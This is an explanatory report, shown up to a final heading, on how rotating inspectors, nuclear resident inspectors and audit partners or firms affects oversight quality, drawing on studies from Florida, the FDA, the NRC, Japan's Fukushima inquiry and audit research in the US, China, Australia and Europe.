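The Argentine loan officers hid bad news partly because they had recommended the loans. Inspectors have less reason to hide problems, since they didn't cook the food or build the machine, but they too report less at sites they already know. Studies comparing returning inspectors with newcomers found this in Florida restaurants, factories that supply international brands, and plants that make medical devices. But a nuclear plant takes far longer to learn than a restaurant, and nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan have both struggled with the drawbacks of short postings.

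### What newcomers find

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections of Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010. They found that new inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspectors had reported on a second visit.

Jin and Lee give two reasons why a change of inspector matters. Inspectors differ in how strict they are and what they care about, so a new one raises different complaints. Inspectors also pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones. The 13 to 18 percent remains after an adjustment for differences between inspectors, and Jin and Lee think attention is the likely cause.

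Florida did not assign its inspectors at random. If supervisors had tended to replace lenient inspectors with strict ones, recorded violations would have risen at each change even if familiarity had no effect. The adjustment should remove most of that problem, but it would not help if supervisors sent a new inspector because conditions at a restaurant were getting worse.

Brands that buy from distant factories rely on private auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Audit teams reported fewer violations at a supplier they had visited before. They also reported fewer when they had less experience or training, when all of them were men, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

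Auditors became stricter with years in the job but laxer at factories they had visited before, which Short and colleagues link to the auditors' ongoing relationships with factories. Moving auditors between factories would break up these relationships and keep the benefit of experience, but it would not change who pays for the audits. As in Florida, assignments were not random, so part of the pattern could arise if returning auditors tended to get the better-run factories.

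Both studies count violations, which cannot show directly whether an inspector has become lax or a site has improved. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, looked instead at what happened after the inspection. They used seven years of data on medical device plants and asked whether the findings of investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) predicted later product recalls. Their statistical model estimates a hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at a given moment, and treats each factor as multiplying it:

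h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, x is the factor of interest (such as an earlier visit by the same investigator), and β measures its effect. The model allows a plant to have more than one recall.

An investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted future recalls well, but return inspections by the same investigator were much less reliable, as Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Recalls also became more frequent after return visits, whatever the investigator's verdict. The hazard of a recall rose by 21 percent after the same investigator's second visit and by 57 percent after the third, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. If both figures are relative to a first visit, a plant with a 10 percent chance of a recall in the year after a first visit would have a chance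 of about 12 percent after a second and 15 percent after a third.

The larger increase is based on only 285 third or later visits by the same investigator, out of the 4,767 inspections that Ball and colleagues list. Another 3,197 were an investigator's first visit to the plant, and 1,285 were a second visit. The FDA's choice of investigator may also explain part of the result. In about 73 percent of repeat visits, the same investigator had done the plant's previous inspection, and an agency might well send an investigator back to a troubled plant to see whether it had fixed its problems. Such a plant would be more likely to have recalls whoever inspected it.

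### Leniency, inattention or a better site

The Florida results largely rule out the possibility that returning inspectors report fewer problems because the site has fixed them. If the restaurants had really improved, new inspectors would also have found less to report, but they reported more. The device study also counts against this explanation, since recalls became more likely. The result for supplier factories is harder to interpret. A factory on its third audit has had two chances to correct its faults, whoever visited, so a fair test has to compare new and returning teams at factories with equally long audit histories.

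Leniency and inattention are difficult to tell apart because both leave violations out of the report. The speed of the change suggests inattention, since Florida inspectors were already noting fewer violations on their second visit to a kitchen, and a single earlier visit is unlikely to have created a friendship. An inspector may also hesitate to cite something they overlooked last time. In the supplier audits, leniency probably played some part, since auditors found fewer violations when the factory was paying them.

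Another explanation, suggested by Siemsen in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, is that a plant familiar with a returning investigator can relax its standards. Even an investigator who is as strict and alert as ever could then miss things, because managers have learned which rooms and records this person tends to check.

Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by comparing types of violation. A lenient inspector would mostly overlook matters of judgment, such as whether a floor is clean enough, while an inattentive one would also miss clear violations, such as a refrigerator that is too warm.

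Inattention isn't capture, and rotation helps with it only by providing a fresh look. So an agency could get much of the benefit by having two inspectors swap restaurants from time to time, without either having to move house. In Florida, newcomers seem to have more than made up for whatever they missed because they didn't know the restaurant.

### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full time at nuclear plants, much as bank supervisors station examiners at large banks. Before 1978, its inspectors traveled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983) describes the switch to resident inspectors, whom the NRC wanted as its "eyes and ears" on site.

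The new arrangement put inspectors in daily contact with the people they oversaw. Residents typically live in the communities around their plants. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and makes them disclose earlier relationships with people who work there, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). It has also limited how long they may stay, but has raised the limit three times. GAO reports the residents' estimate that a plant takes one to two years to learn, which the last column of the table uses.

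| Date | Longest stay | Main reason | Share of a full stay spent learning the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear that frequent contact would cost residents their objectivity | 33–67% |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving | 20–40% |
| 1997–98 | 7 years | Budget savings | 14–29% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts | 10–20% |

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's top staff official, describes the early history. In 1981 mortgage rates were high and the government did not fully reimburse the cost of moving. GAO adds that the NRC had seen no problem with objectivity and expected a second resident inspector at many sites to reduce the risk. The seven-year limit began as a way to save $1.75 million by suspending relocations for two years. In 1998 the commissioners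 kept it because of "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC, 1998).

The commissioners approved the ten-year limit in September 2025 because of "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Commissioner Hanson had written that having to move at least every seven years made it hard to fill the posts and keep people in them (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). In June 2026 the agency extended the ten-year limit to residents at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on their objectivity (NRC, 2026).

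### The case against moving residents

In 1983 GAO recommended that the NRC encourage resident inspectors to move but not require it. The NRC had not yet enforced its five-year limit because it feared that many residents would resign. Relocating would have cost them an average of $7,700 each. The agency's annual loss of reactor inspectors had already risen from 3.5 to 17 percent when it began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, and most of those who left had received notice of a posting or expected one. A replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training.

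GAO's other argument concerned party-specific knowledge, which mattered because American plants had no standard design and utilities ran them differently. Some residents said that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noticed began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. A newcomer with a fresh look might see each fault but miss the pattern. The 21 residents GAO interviewed had an obvious interest in not being moved, and GAO did not choose them at random, but the claim is specific and believable.

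The evidence that long stays did no harm was weaker. Canada's regulator had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move. It told GAO it had not identified a single potential case of lost objectivity, but a captured regulator might say the same. GAO also described the NRC's methods of testing objectivity as limited. One clear breach it reported involved a regional inspector who had accepted free show tickets from a utility employee, so traveling inspectors were also at risk.

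GAO preferred measures that left the resident in place. Supervisors could visit every month instead of every quarter, and the NRC could change a resident's supervisor every three years, which would give the resident's work a fresh look without losing knowledge of the plant. Residents could also occasionally spend about two weeks at another plant. One resident said that some standards are subjective ("how 'clean' is 'clean'?") and that seeing other plants helps an inspector judge their own. GAO lists its recommendation as implemented, although Callan's paper shows that the NRC still had a five-year limit in 1997 and that most extensions needed senior management's approval.

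### How long residents really stayed

In November 1997, ordinary residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years, and senior residents for 2.13 years. These figures cover only time served so far. If all stays within each group were the same length and arrivals were evenly spread, complete stays would be about twice as long, or 2.7 years for ordinary residents and 4.3 for senior residents. Many residents must therefore have left well before the five-year limit.

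The average resident was therefore still learning the plant. Of roughly 175 residents and senior residents, 39 left the program in the 1997 fiscal year, twice the rate of three years earlier. Job announcements drew almost no applicants from within the agency, so the NRC often hired outsiders and sent them to plants before they had finished qualifying. Callan still believed the five-year policy had helped keep residents objective, but gave no measurements to support this.

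When turnover is this high, a time limit adds little protection against familiarity, because few people stay long enough to reach it. It can still do harm if the fear of a forced move discourages people from applying. In October 2013, about 148 residents worked at 67 facilities, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. If all of them served the maximum, a seven-year limit would open about 21 posts a year and a ten-year limit about 15. The real difference is smaller because some people leave early under either rule.

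Letting inspectors stay longer does not address other causes of vacancies, such as slow hiring. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency retained staff well but took an average of 148 days to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year, compared with a federal standard of 80. Staffing had begun to improve before the ten-year limit could have had much effect. Aird (2025) counted nine resident offices that were less than 90 percent staffed in 2024, and *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) counted seven in 2025.

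### Exceptions and safeguards

The inspector general also investigated a complaint about an inspector who had completed an assignment at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the same operator, and then become a resident inspector at the operator's neighboring plant. The complaint alleged that this history meant the inspector could not be objective. The inspector general found no breach of policy but concluded that the NRC's rules were inconsistent. One manual set a seven-year maximum, while another, revised in 2024, let senior managers send an inspector back to the same plant even with no other assignment in between. The inspector general warned that this inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

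Managers deciding on a repeat assignment may consider whether other qualified candidates are available and whether the plant's senior leaders have changed. A change of leaders addresses the worry about personal familiarity, because it ends the inspector's relationships with those who left. It helps less if the inspector has come to share the company's outlook, which may persist under new leaders.

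The NRC responded by removing the blanket limit from the first manual and keeping the exceptions in the second, its Office of the Inspector General reported later in 2025. The new ten-year maximum has the same exceptions, so an inspector can stay longer than ten years. NRC staff had concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The commissioners ordered a later assessment of the change, but asked only about its effects on recruitment and retention, so the longer limit could appear successful even if inspections had become weaker.

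The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how a departing resident inspector hands over duties and makes sure the newcomer knows the site. This handover should reduce the loss of knowledge, and it gives the newcomer a chance to notice what the predecessor left out. But under a ten-year limit, it may happen only once a decade.

Visiting teams can give a plant a fresh look between rotations of its resident inspectors. These visits matter more as residents stay longer, but in 2026 the NRC decided to cut back one of them, the review of how well a plant finds and corrects its own problems. The team will come every three years, with two fewer members and a narrower task. The NRC also missed its 2025 target for giving residents experience beyond their own plants. It blamed a government shutdown and expected the figure to recover.

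### Japan's rotating regulators

From 2001 to 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw Japan's nuclear plants. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. NISA officials typically moved to a new post every few years, often elsewhere in the ministry. Japanese ministries commonly move staff this way to train generalists, not to prevent capture, but the practice shows how short tenures can affect oversight of a difficult subject.

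In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, whose 2012 report called the accident "manmade." The commission found that the regulators lacked the expertise to ensure safety, and that this had led to "regulatory capture."

Officials who knew less than the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not easily challenge it. TEPCO used its greater knowledge, and pressure through the utilities' trade federation, to delay or weaken new requirements. The regulators often let operators decide whether to adopt safety measures. They and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulators did not make the company act. The commission described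 a reversal of roles, in which the regulated party had more power than the regulator. Frequent moves would have made the officials more dependent on the company for information.

### Did rotation cause the capture?

Rotation was at most one cause among several. The commission traced much of TEPCO's influence to its close relationship with METI. An official who expected to return to the ministry's other departments had reason not to obstruct a policy the ministry supported. Officials would have had this incentive even after ten years at NISA, because it came from where they went next.

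The regulators had also committed themselves to the claim that existing plants were safe. New requirements could cast doubt on that claim and help opponents who were suing to close the plants. Longer service would not have removed this reason to avoid new requirements and might have strengthened it, since officials would have had more of their own past assurances to defend.

Japan's experience also shows that expertise alone was not enough. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission consisted of academic specialists, who did not rotate through ministry posts, but its 1990 design guide told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, which is what happened at Fukushima. If lack of expertise had been the main problem, the commission should have done much better.

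The American program suggests that rotation does the most damage when it moves officials out of their field. In 1997 senior residents had spent an average of about two years at their current plant but almost ten at the NRC. When they moved, they left behind their knowledge of one plant but could still use their knowledge of reactors and regulation. A NISA official who moved to a post outside nuclear regulation took both kinds of knowledge away from the agency. The comparison makes it plausible that rotation weakened Japan's regulators, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to show how much.

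Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of METI. The law that created it includes a "no-return rule," which bars the authority's staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. The investigation commission had wanted the rule to apply without exceptions from the start, but the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical support organization, which added more specialists to its staff.

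The no-return rule removes officials' hope of a later career in the ministry that promotes nuclear power, but it does not limit how long they may stay in nuclear regulation. Keeping them there should help them build expertise. It also means that a small group of specialists may deal with the same few utilities for most of their careers, which brings back the risk of familiarity that the NRC's time limits were meant to reduce.

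## Audit partners

A public company pays the firm that audits its accounts, the same arrangement under which factory auditors reported fewer violations. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and an audit partner leads the outside team that checks them. The partner decides what to test, whether to accept the managers' estimates (such as how many customers will never pay), and whether the firm can state that the accounts follow the rules. A partner who disagrees with an estimate can insist on a correction, but this may annoy a client the firm wants to keep.

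Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, illustrates the firm's interest with numbers. An audit firm that earns a profit of $10 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years has $100 at stake. A rule that ends the relationship after five years halves that amount, while a rule that changes only the partner does not change it.

Partners do only a small part of the audit work themselves. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) analyzed US data in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. The median audit took 6,530 hours, and the median lead partner spent 293 hours. A second partner, the review partner, typically spent about 50 hours checking the lead partner's work.

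### How long a partner may stay

American accountants introduced partner rotation themselves in the 1970s, after Congress had investigated their industry. A lead partner could stay on a client's audit for up to seven years and return after two. After the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act cut the maximum to five years for both lead and review partners, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, set a cooling-off period of five years.

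Other countries chose different combinations, which Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025) list in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*. The last column of the table shows the share of time one partner could lead a company's audit if they always returned as soon as the rules allow.

| Jurisdiction | Longest term | Cooling-off period | Largest share of years under one partner |
|---|---|---|---|
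| US before Sarbanes-Oxley | 7 years | 2 years | 78% |
| US now, UK, Canada | 5 years | 5 years | 50% |
| European Union | 7 years | 3 years | 70% |
| New Zealand | 7 years | 5 years | 58% |
| South Africa | 5 years | 2 years | 71% |
| Australia from 2004 | 5 years | 2 years | 71% |
| Australia since December 2023 | 5 years | 5 years | 50% |

The cooling-off period therefore matters about as much as the term. When the SEC consulted on its rule, many large audit firms supported rotation but asked for a shorter break. Gipper and colleagues cite one commentator's warning that a partner could stay in touch with the client through a short break as a "relationship partner." A short break could also weaken the successor check, since a newcomer who expects to hand the client back has less reason to expose the predecessor's mistakes.

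### Measures of audit quality

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, because an audit that missed a problem looks like one that had no problem to find, so they use several indirect measures.

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, and it suggests that the audit missed something. The error counts against the partner who approved the accounts, but its later announcement may be to the credit of a new partner who found it. In the data from Gipper and colleagues, companies later restated 17 percent of their annual accounts. Restatements include only the errors that someone finds, so a company with a series of captured partners could have none.

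An audit adjustment is a correction that the auditor obtains before the company publishes its accounts. It shows directly that the auditor caught a problem, but not what else the auditor missed. Adjustments may also increase just because managers' drafts got worse. Few researchers can use this measure, since they need to know what the accounts looked like before the audit.

Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not received in cash. Gipper and colleagues measure their size as

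absolute accruals = |net income − operating cash flow| / average total assets.

A company with a profit of $10 million, operating cash flow of $4 million and average assets of $100 million has accruals of $6 million, or 6 percent of assets. Managers who want to inflate profit often do it through accruals, which depend on the managers' own estimates. An honest company that is growing fast and selling on credit also has large accruals, so researchers estimate a normal level from figures such as sales growth and treat the rest, called abnormal accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation. The measure is popular because almost every listed company publishes the necessary figures, but it is the least direct of the three.

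The US has another source, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors and inspects some of their audits. Its inspectors judge the audit rather than the accounts. But they examined only 9 percent of the audits in the data. They found serious gaps in 34 percent of those.

### Corrections around the handover in China

Since 2006, Chinese audit firms have had to report each public company's pre-audit earnings to the Ministry of Finance, so the ministry can see whether the auditor obtained a correction. Chinese audit reports also name the partners. Lennox, Wu and Zhang combined the two sources in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, which CUHK Business School summarizes. They studied 6,341 company-years (one company in one year) from 2006 to 2010, when the rules generally required partners to stop auditing a company after five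 years.

Audit adjustments were more common in the year before a partner's mandatory departure and in the successor's first year. Zhang attributes the first increase to the prospect of a successor checking the partner's work, which also influenced the Argentine loan officers, because a successor's complaints could damage the departing partner's standing in the firm. But a departing partner also has less need to stay on good terms with the client, and counting adjustments cannot distinguish between the two motives.

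The increase in corrections during a new partner's first year suggests that the new partner examines the accounts afresh. Managers may also have tried more aggressive figures on a partner they didn't know, which would lead to more corrections too. Even then, the new partners caught these problems while knowing less about the client.

### Five years with an American partner

The US did not require audit firms to name their partners until 2017, so researchers had to infer when partners changed. Litt and colleagues (2014), whose study Biswas and colleagues describe, assumed that a partner always left five years after a company hired a new audit firm. They found that the quality of the accounts was lower in the two years after these assumed changes. The PCAOB later gave Gipper and colleagues confidential records of who led each audit. In those records, 38 percent of partner changes within a firm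 occurred before the five-year limit, so Litt and colleagues probably got many of their dates wrong.

The records cover 17,903 company-years at 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, including 2,385 rotations at the limit. The basic model is

quality = β × tenure + controls + fixed effects + error.

Tenure runs from one to five years, and β is the average change in quality with each additional year under the same partner. For accruals and restatements, the fixed effects remove all permanent differences between companies, so the model in effect compares each company with itself at different points in a partner's term.

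Audit quality hardly changed with a partner's tenure. Accruals moved by about 0.02 percent of a company's assets per year of tenure, and a change as small as 0.07 percent would have been detectable. The share of accounts that later needed correcting barely changed either. The rate at which companies announced restatements did fall during a partner's term, by about half a percentage point per year compared with an average of 6 percent, which suggests that new partners found some old errors.

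Gipper and colleagues conclude that audit quality does not decline over a partner's five years and that new partners bring little benefit from a fresh look. The evidence from inspections is less conclusive, as the sample is much smaller. Within the usual margin of error, the share of audits with serious gaps could have fallen by about 4 percentage points between the first and fifth years or risen by about 9. In the audit firms' own inspections, the rate of major failings rose by 0.8 percentage points per year of tenure, against an average of 8.8 percent. This may be a sign of declining quality, although chance could also explain it.

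The effect of a fresh look may also be somewhat stronger than the paper suggests. One version of its analysis treats each year of a partner's term separately and checks whether auditors had warned of weak financial controls when the accounts later proved wrong. Such warnings were 5 percentage points more common in a partner's first year than in the third, against an average of 10 percent.

Rotation had a clearer effect on audit work and its price. The table compares each year of a partner's term with the third year. Asterisks mark differences too small to distinguish from chance.

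| Year of term | Audit fee | Total audit hours | Lead partner's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4% | +2.3% | +3.3% |
| 2 | −0.4%* | +1.0% | +1.6%* |
| 4 | +0.8% | −0.5%* | −4.4% |
| 5 | +0.7%* | +0.4%* | −15.4% |

In a new partner's first year, a typical client pays about $19,000 less in fees, and the audit takes about 150 more hours. The lower fee probably reflects bargaining, since it appeared mainly in cities where audit firms faced more competition. The extra hours may explain why a new partner's lack of knowledge does so little visible harm.

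When a partner left early without an obvious reason such as retirement or promotion, the PCAOB was 15 percentage points more likely to have found severe failings in that partner's last audit. Audit firms seem to remove some weak partners, and clients may drive out strict ones, so simple comparisons of tenure are misleading here too. Gipper and colleagues mention that Arthur Andersen removed Carl Bass from its Enron work and that KPMG removed Ronald Safran from its Xerox audit.

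### Signs of harm after a rotation

In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020) searched more than 1.3 million company filings and letters for mentions of partner changes and identified 171 mandatory rotations between 2003 and 2019. They saw no sign that new partners brought a fresh look. Accounts from the first year or two after a rotation were somewhat more likely to contain a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors), especially if the audit firm was also fairly new to the company.

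Kuang and colleagues call this evidence limited, and their sample is small and consists mostly of large companies. But the most obvious bias in counting restatements works against their result. A successor can uncover errors from a departing partner's last year, while errors from a newcomer's first year may stay hidden until the newcomer leaves. This should make newcomers look better than they are.

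Newcomers may find old errors and also make new ones. Gipper and colleagues saw signs of both when a new lead partner joined an audit along with a new review partner or senior manager. Early in the new team's term, companies announced more restatements of past accounts, and the new team's own audits more often missed errors that came to light later. Each rate was about 2 percentage points higher than when the lead partner changed alone. People who stay on an audit therefore seem to limit both the benefits and the drawbacks of changing the lead partner.

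### Smaller companies and banks

Most American studies cover large audit firms, which have the staff to prepare for a change of partner. Biswas and colleagues examined the whole Australian market from 2004 to 2023, using 25,756 company-years of data. They counted 1,573 mandatory partner rotations, 5,167 voluntary ones and 2,668 changes of audit firm. The quality of accruals did not change after either kind of partner rotation or over the rest of the new partner's term. The same was true at small audit firms and small companies. They measured only accruals because Australia lacks usable data on restatements.

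Biswas and colleagues take the steady quality as a sign that the five-year rule works. But quality would also stay steady if partners were never at risk of capture, or if their growing knowledge of the client made up for declining skepticism. A study of partners who all leave within five years cannot distinguish these explanations.

Better evidence comes from before 2004, when Australian partners could stay longer. Biswas and colleagues cite studies from that period showing lower audit quality once a partner had served more than seven years. Carey and Simnett (2006) found this decline only in smaller audit firms. These findings support some limit on tenure, at least where a firm has few internal checks, but not necessarily one as short as five years.

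US bank holding companies have had to give the Federal Reserve their audit partners' names since 2005. The rotation rule doesn't apply to private companies, so some partners stayed at private banks for more than five years. In *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2022) used these confidential records for 2006 to 2019 and found that the loan-loss allowance, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad, rose with partner tenure, particularly at public banks and at small banks.

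Bhat and colleagues conclude that partners become more demanding as they learn about a bank. This is plausible for small banks, which often accept whatever their auditors recommend, according to examiners the researchers spoke to. But a higher allowance isn't always a sign of a stricter auditor. Banks can build up excessive allowances in good years and draw on them later to make profits look steady. Auditors often restricted allowances during this period to prevent that. At a bank that wanted a larger cushion, a rising allowance could mean that the partner had become more lenient.

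### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Chinese study counted problems that auditors caught before publication, while the American and Australian studies mostly examined published accounts. In China, adjustments were also most common at the start and end of a partner's term. The main American model could miss such a pattern because it fits a straight line through the five years, and that line can be almost flat when both ends are high.

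The legal setting may also matter. Gipper and colleagues point out that American auditors face expensive lawsuits, regular inspections, and scrutiny from investors and analysts. These pressures give a partner reason to be careful every year, which leaves less for rotation to improve. This explanation is reasonable but untested. A study of audit adjustments in the US would help show whether the country or the measure accounts for the difference.

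Rotation can also have little effect because the new partner is much like the old one. Bhat and colleagues found some evidence that individual partners influenced loan-loss allowances around the 2008 financial crisis, but none in the years after. Large audit firms give all their partners the same methods and have specialists review difficult judgments. If these controls work, they limit both a long-serving partner's room to favor a client and what a new partner can add.

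### Shadowing

Audit firms know years in advance when a partner must leave, and they prepare for it. In "shadowing," the successor joins the audit before taking charge and learns about the client from the outgoing partner. The 20 American audit partners interviewed for *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations* (Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues, 2020) described rotation as a long process rather than a single event. Biswas and colleagues report that in the year or years before the change, the successor attends as a "relationship partner" with no power to make decisions.

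The working hours that Gipper and colleagues analyzed fit this description. At clients of above-average size, total partner hours on the audit rose by almost 4 percent in the fifth year while the lead partner's hours fell by about 16 percent, so someone else, most likely the successor, was evidently putting in time. New partners at these clients then needed no significant extra time in their first year, while those at smaller clients needed about 6 percent more. The two sets of figures come from different years, so they support shadowing only indirectly.

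Partners have good reason to want this preparation. The 178 American audit partners in Daugherty and colleagues' study (2012), as summarized by Biswas and colleagues, thought it took up to three years to understand a new client fully. Under a five-year limit, that could leave only two years of work with a full understanding of the client. In Tapestry Networks' *Relationship between the audit committee and external auditor* (2024), board members who deal with auditors at large companies also stressed the importance of a smooth change.

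The same preparation could reduce the successor's independence. Someone who spends a year or two learning from the outgoing partner may absorb that partner's assumptions, including the wrong ones. A successor who was present when the predecessor accepted a doubtful figure may also find it awkward to object to it later. The successor would then have a past decision to defend, which rotation is meant to prevent.

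The choice of successor raises a similar concern. Dodgson and colleagues found that firms typically do not assign partners at random. An earlier summary of the interviews, *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Audit Partner Transitions*, lists pressure from clients among the factors that firms weigh when they plan a rotation. A firm that wants to keep a client has reason to send someone the client will like. It may also choose a partner for legitimate reasons, such as the partner's experience in the client's industry.

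Shadowing could instead strengthen the successor check, because the successor sees the facts while the outgoing partner can still correct the accounts. This depends on whom the successor can tell about a problem. If the successor raises it only with the outgoing partner, it may get fixed, but the firm will not learn that the outgoing partner had overlooked it.

No study has measured the effect of shadowing on independence. The closest evidence comes from Gipper and colleagues, who found similar trends in audit quality at large clients, where shadowing seems common, and at smaller ones, where they saw no sign of it. If shadowing seriously weakened the fresh look, or if new partners badly needed shadowing to prepare, those trends should have differed. Perhaps new partners at smaller clients made up for their lack of preparation by working longer. The measures may also be too crude to detect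 a modest loss of independence.

### An experiment on trust

In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out another weakness of company records. Auditors tend to drop clients that report aggressively, and those clients often leave to find a more agreeable auditor. Long relationships therefore tend to involve more honest companies, regardless of how tenure affects the auditor. They avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment by randomly assigning people to fixed or changing pairs.

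In Smith and Howard's *Studying the effects of mandatory audit firm rotation*, college students played 20 rounds in pairs during 90-minute sessions. One member of each pair acted as a manager and the other as an auditor, although the instructions used neutral terms. Half the participants kept the same partner throughout, and the others switched several times.

In each round the manager chose conservative or aggressive reporting and could send the auditor a message about it, which might be a lie. The auditor chose a cheap audit or an expensive one. The auditor did better with a cheap audit if the manager had reported conservatively, and with an expensive one if not. The manager did better by reporting aggressively if the audit was cheap, and conservatively if it was expensive. No pair of choices was stable, because one player could always do better by switching. The auditor had to judge how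 far to trust that particular manager.

The effect of rotation depended on which question the auditors were considering. When they focused on how likely the manager's claim was to be true, auditors in fixed pairs became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they focused on the risk that the claim was false, auditors in fixed pairs were suitably skeptical, and those who rotated trusted too much.

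Bowlin and colleagues attribute this to the confidence that comes with experience. After many rounds with the same manager, an auditor looking for reasons to believe the manager can think of plenty, and so can one looking for reasons to doubt. A newcomer has little evidence for either view. Familiarity can therefore strengthen suspicion as well as trust, which the usual argument for rotation overlooks.

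They suggest that training auditors to ask whether a claim might be false could improve audits at a lower cost than rotation. This is worth trying, but an experiment in which anonymous students played 20 rounds is weak evidence about how an audit partner and a finance director behave over five years. The students could not become friends, and nobody's fee or career depended on keeping a client. The experiment also had no successor who would review an auditor's earlier decisions, so it could not reproduce the pressure that may have led departing partners in China to correct their clients' accounts.

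## Audit firms

When a rule requires a company to change its whole audit firm and not just the partner, a competitor takes over with its own staff and its own way of planning an audit. Unlike a new partner at the same firm, the new auditors have no colleagues to protect if they find fault with last year's audit.

The competitor also has almost no knowledge specific to the client. A new partner can ask the team why a figure looks odd, but a new firm mostly has to ask the client. To limit this loss, EU law requires the departing firm to prepare a file for its successor and share relevant information about the company and its latest audit. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) surveyed people involved with Dutch audits, and more of them saw room for improvement in this file than in any other part of the handover. One respondent objected that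 a heavily regulated transition leaves little of the new firm's fresh perspective. When only the partner changes, shadowing the outgoing partner creates the same difficulty.

### How the United States and Europe came to differ

American accountants chose partner rotation in the 1970s to avoid the high cost of changing firms. The idea of rotating firms returned after Enron, as Florio (2024) recounts in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*. In 2003 the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the expense and the loss of knowledge. It suggested waiting to see what the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms achieved.

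The PCAOB reopened the question of mandatory firm rotation in 2011 with a consultation paper. The board received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed, and never made a formal proposal. In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring it. The bill did not become law, but the PCAOB gave up the idea anyway. Tysiac reported in *EU member states approve mandatory audit firm rotation* that board member Jay Hanson said rotation was no longer on the active agenda.

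Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms at least every nine years. Few other countries that adopted mandatory rotation kept it. South Korea required it only from 2006 to 2010, and Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic also abandoned it.

The 2008 financial crisis revived the idea of mandatory audit firm rotation in Europe. In a 2010 consultation paper, the European Commission argued that a new partner was unlikely to criticize a former colleague's work. It also hoped that rotation would help smaller audit firms win large clients. The Commission first proposed a limit of six years, but Regulation 537/2014 set it at ten. The rule covers listed companies, banks and insurers and took effect in June 2016, with transitional periods for companies with long-serving auditors.

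Member states may shorten the basic limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company invites competing bids or 24 if it hires another audit firm to share the work. The national regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases. After leaving, a firm must wait four years before auditing the company again. A company that always rehired its old firm as soon as possible could have the same auditor 71 percent of the time under the basic limit, 83 percent with competing bids and 86 percent with a shared audit. The longer limits lose much of the intended benefit of firm rotation, because a firm that expects to keep a client for two decades has a lot of income to protect.

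The Commission has no plans to change these limits. In September 2025 the EU's financial services commissioner, Albuquerque (2025), said in *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque* that there was no "compelling case for far-reaching changes" to the audit rules. The Commission would look only at how national authorities supervise auditors. In March 2026 those authorities discussed their response to a consultation on supervision, according to their joint committee, CEAOB (2026). Forvis Mazars' webinar notice, *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee*, mentions a possible initiative on supervision later in the year.

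As a compromise, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in 2020 that companies invite bids for their audit every ten years or explain why they had not. Under such a rule, an audit firm would know that it might lose the client, but a company satisfied with its auditor could keep the firm and the knowledge it had built up. However, the company would still choose its own auditor, so a firm that had been too lenient might win the contract again.

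### Why 128 studies do not settle the question

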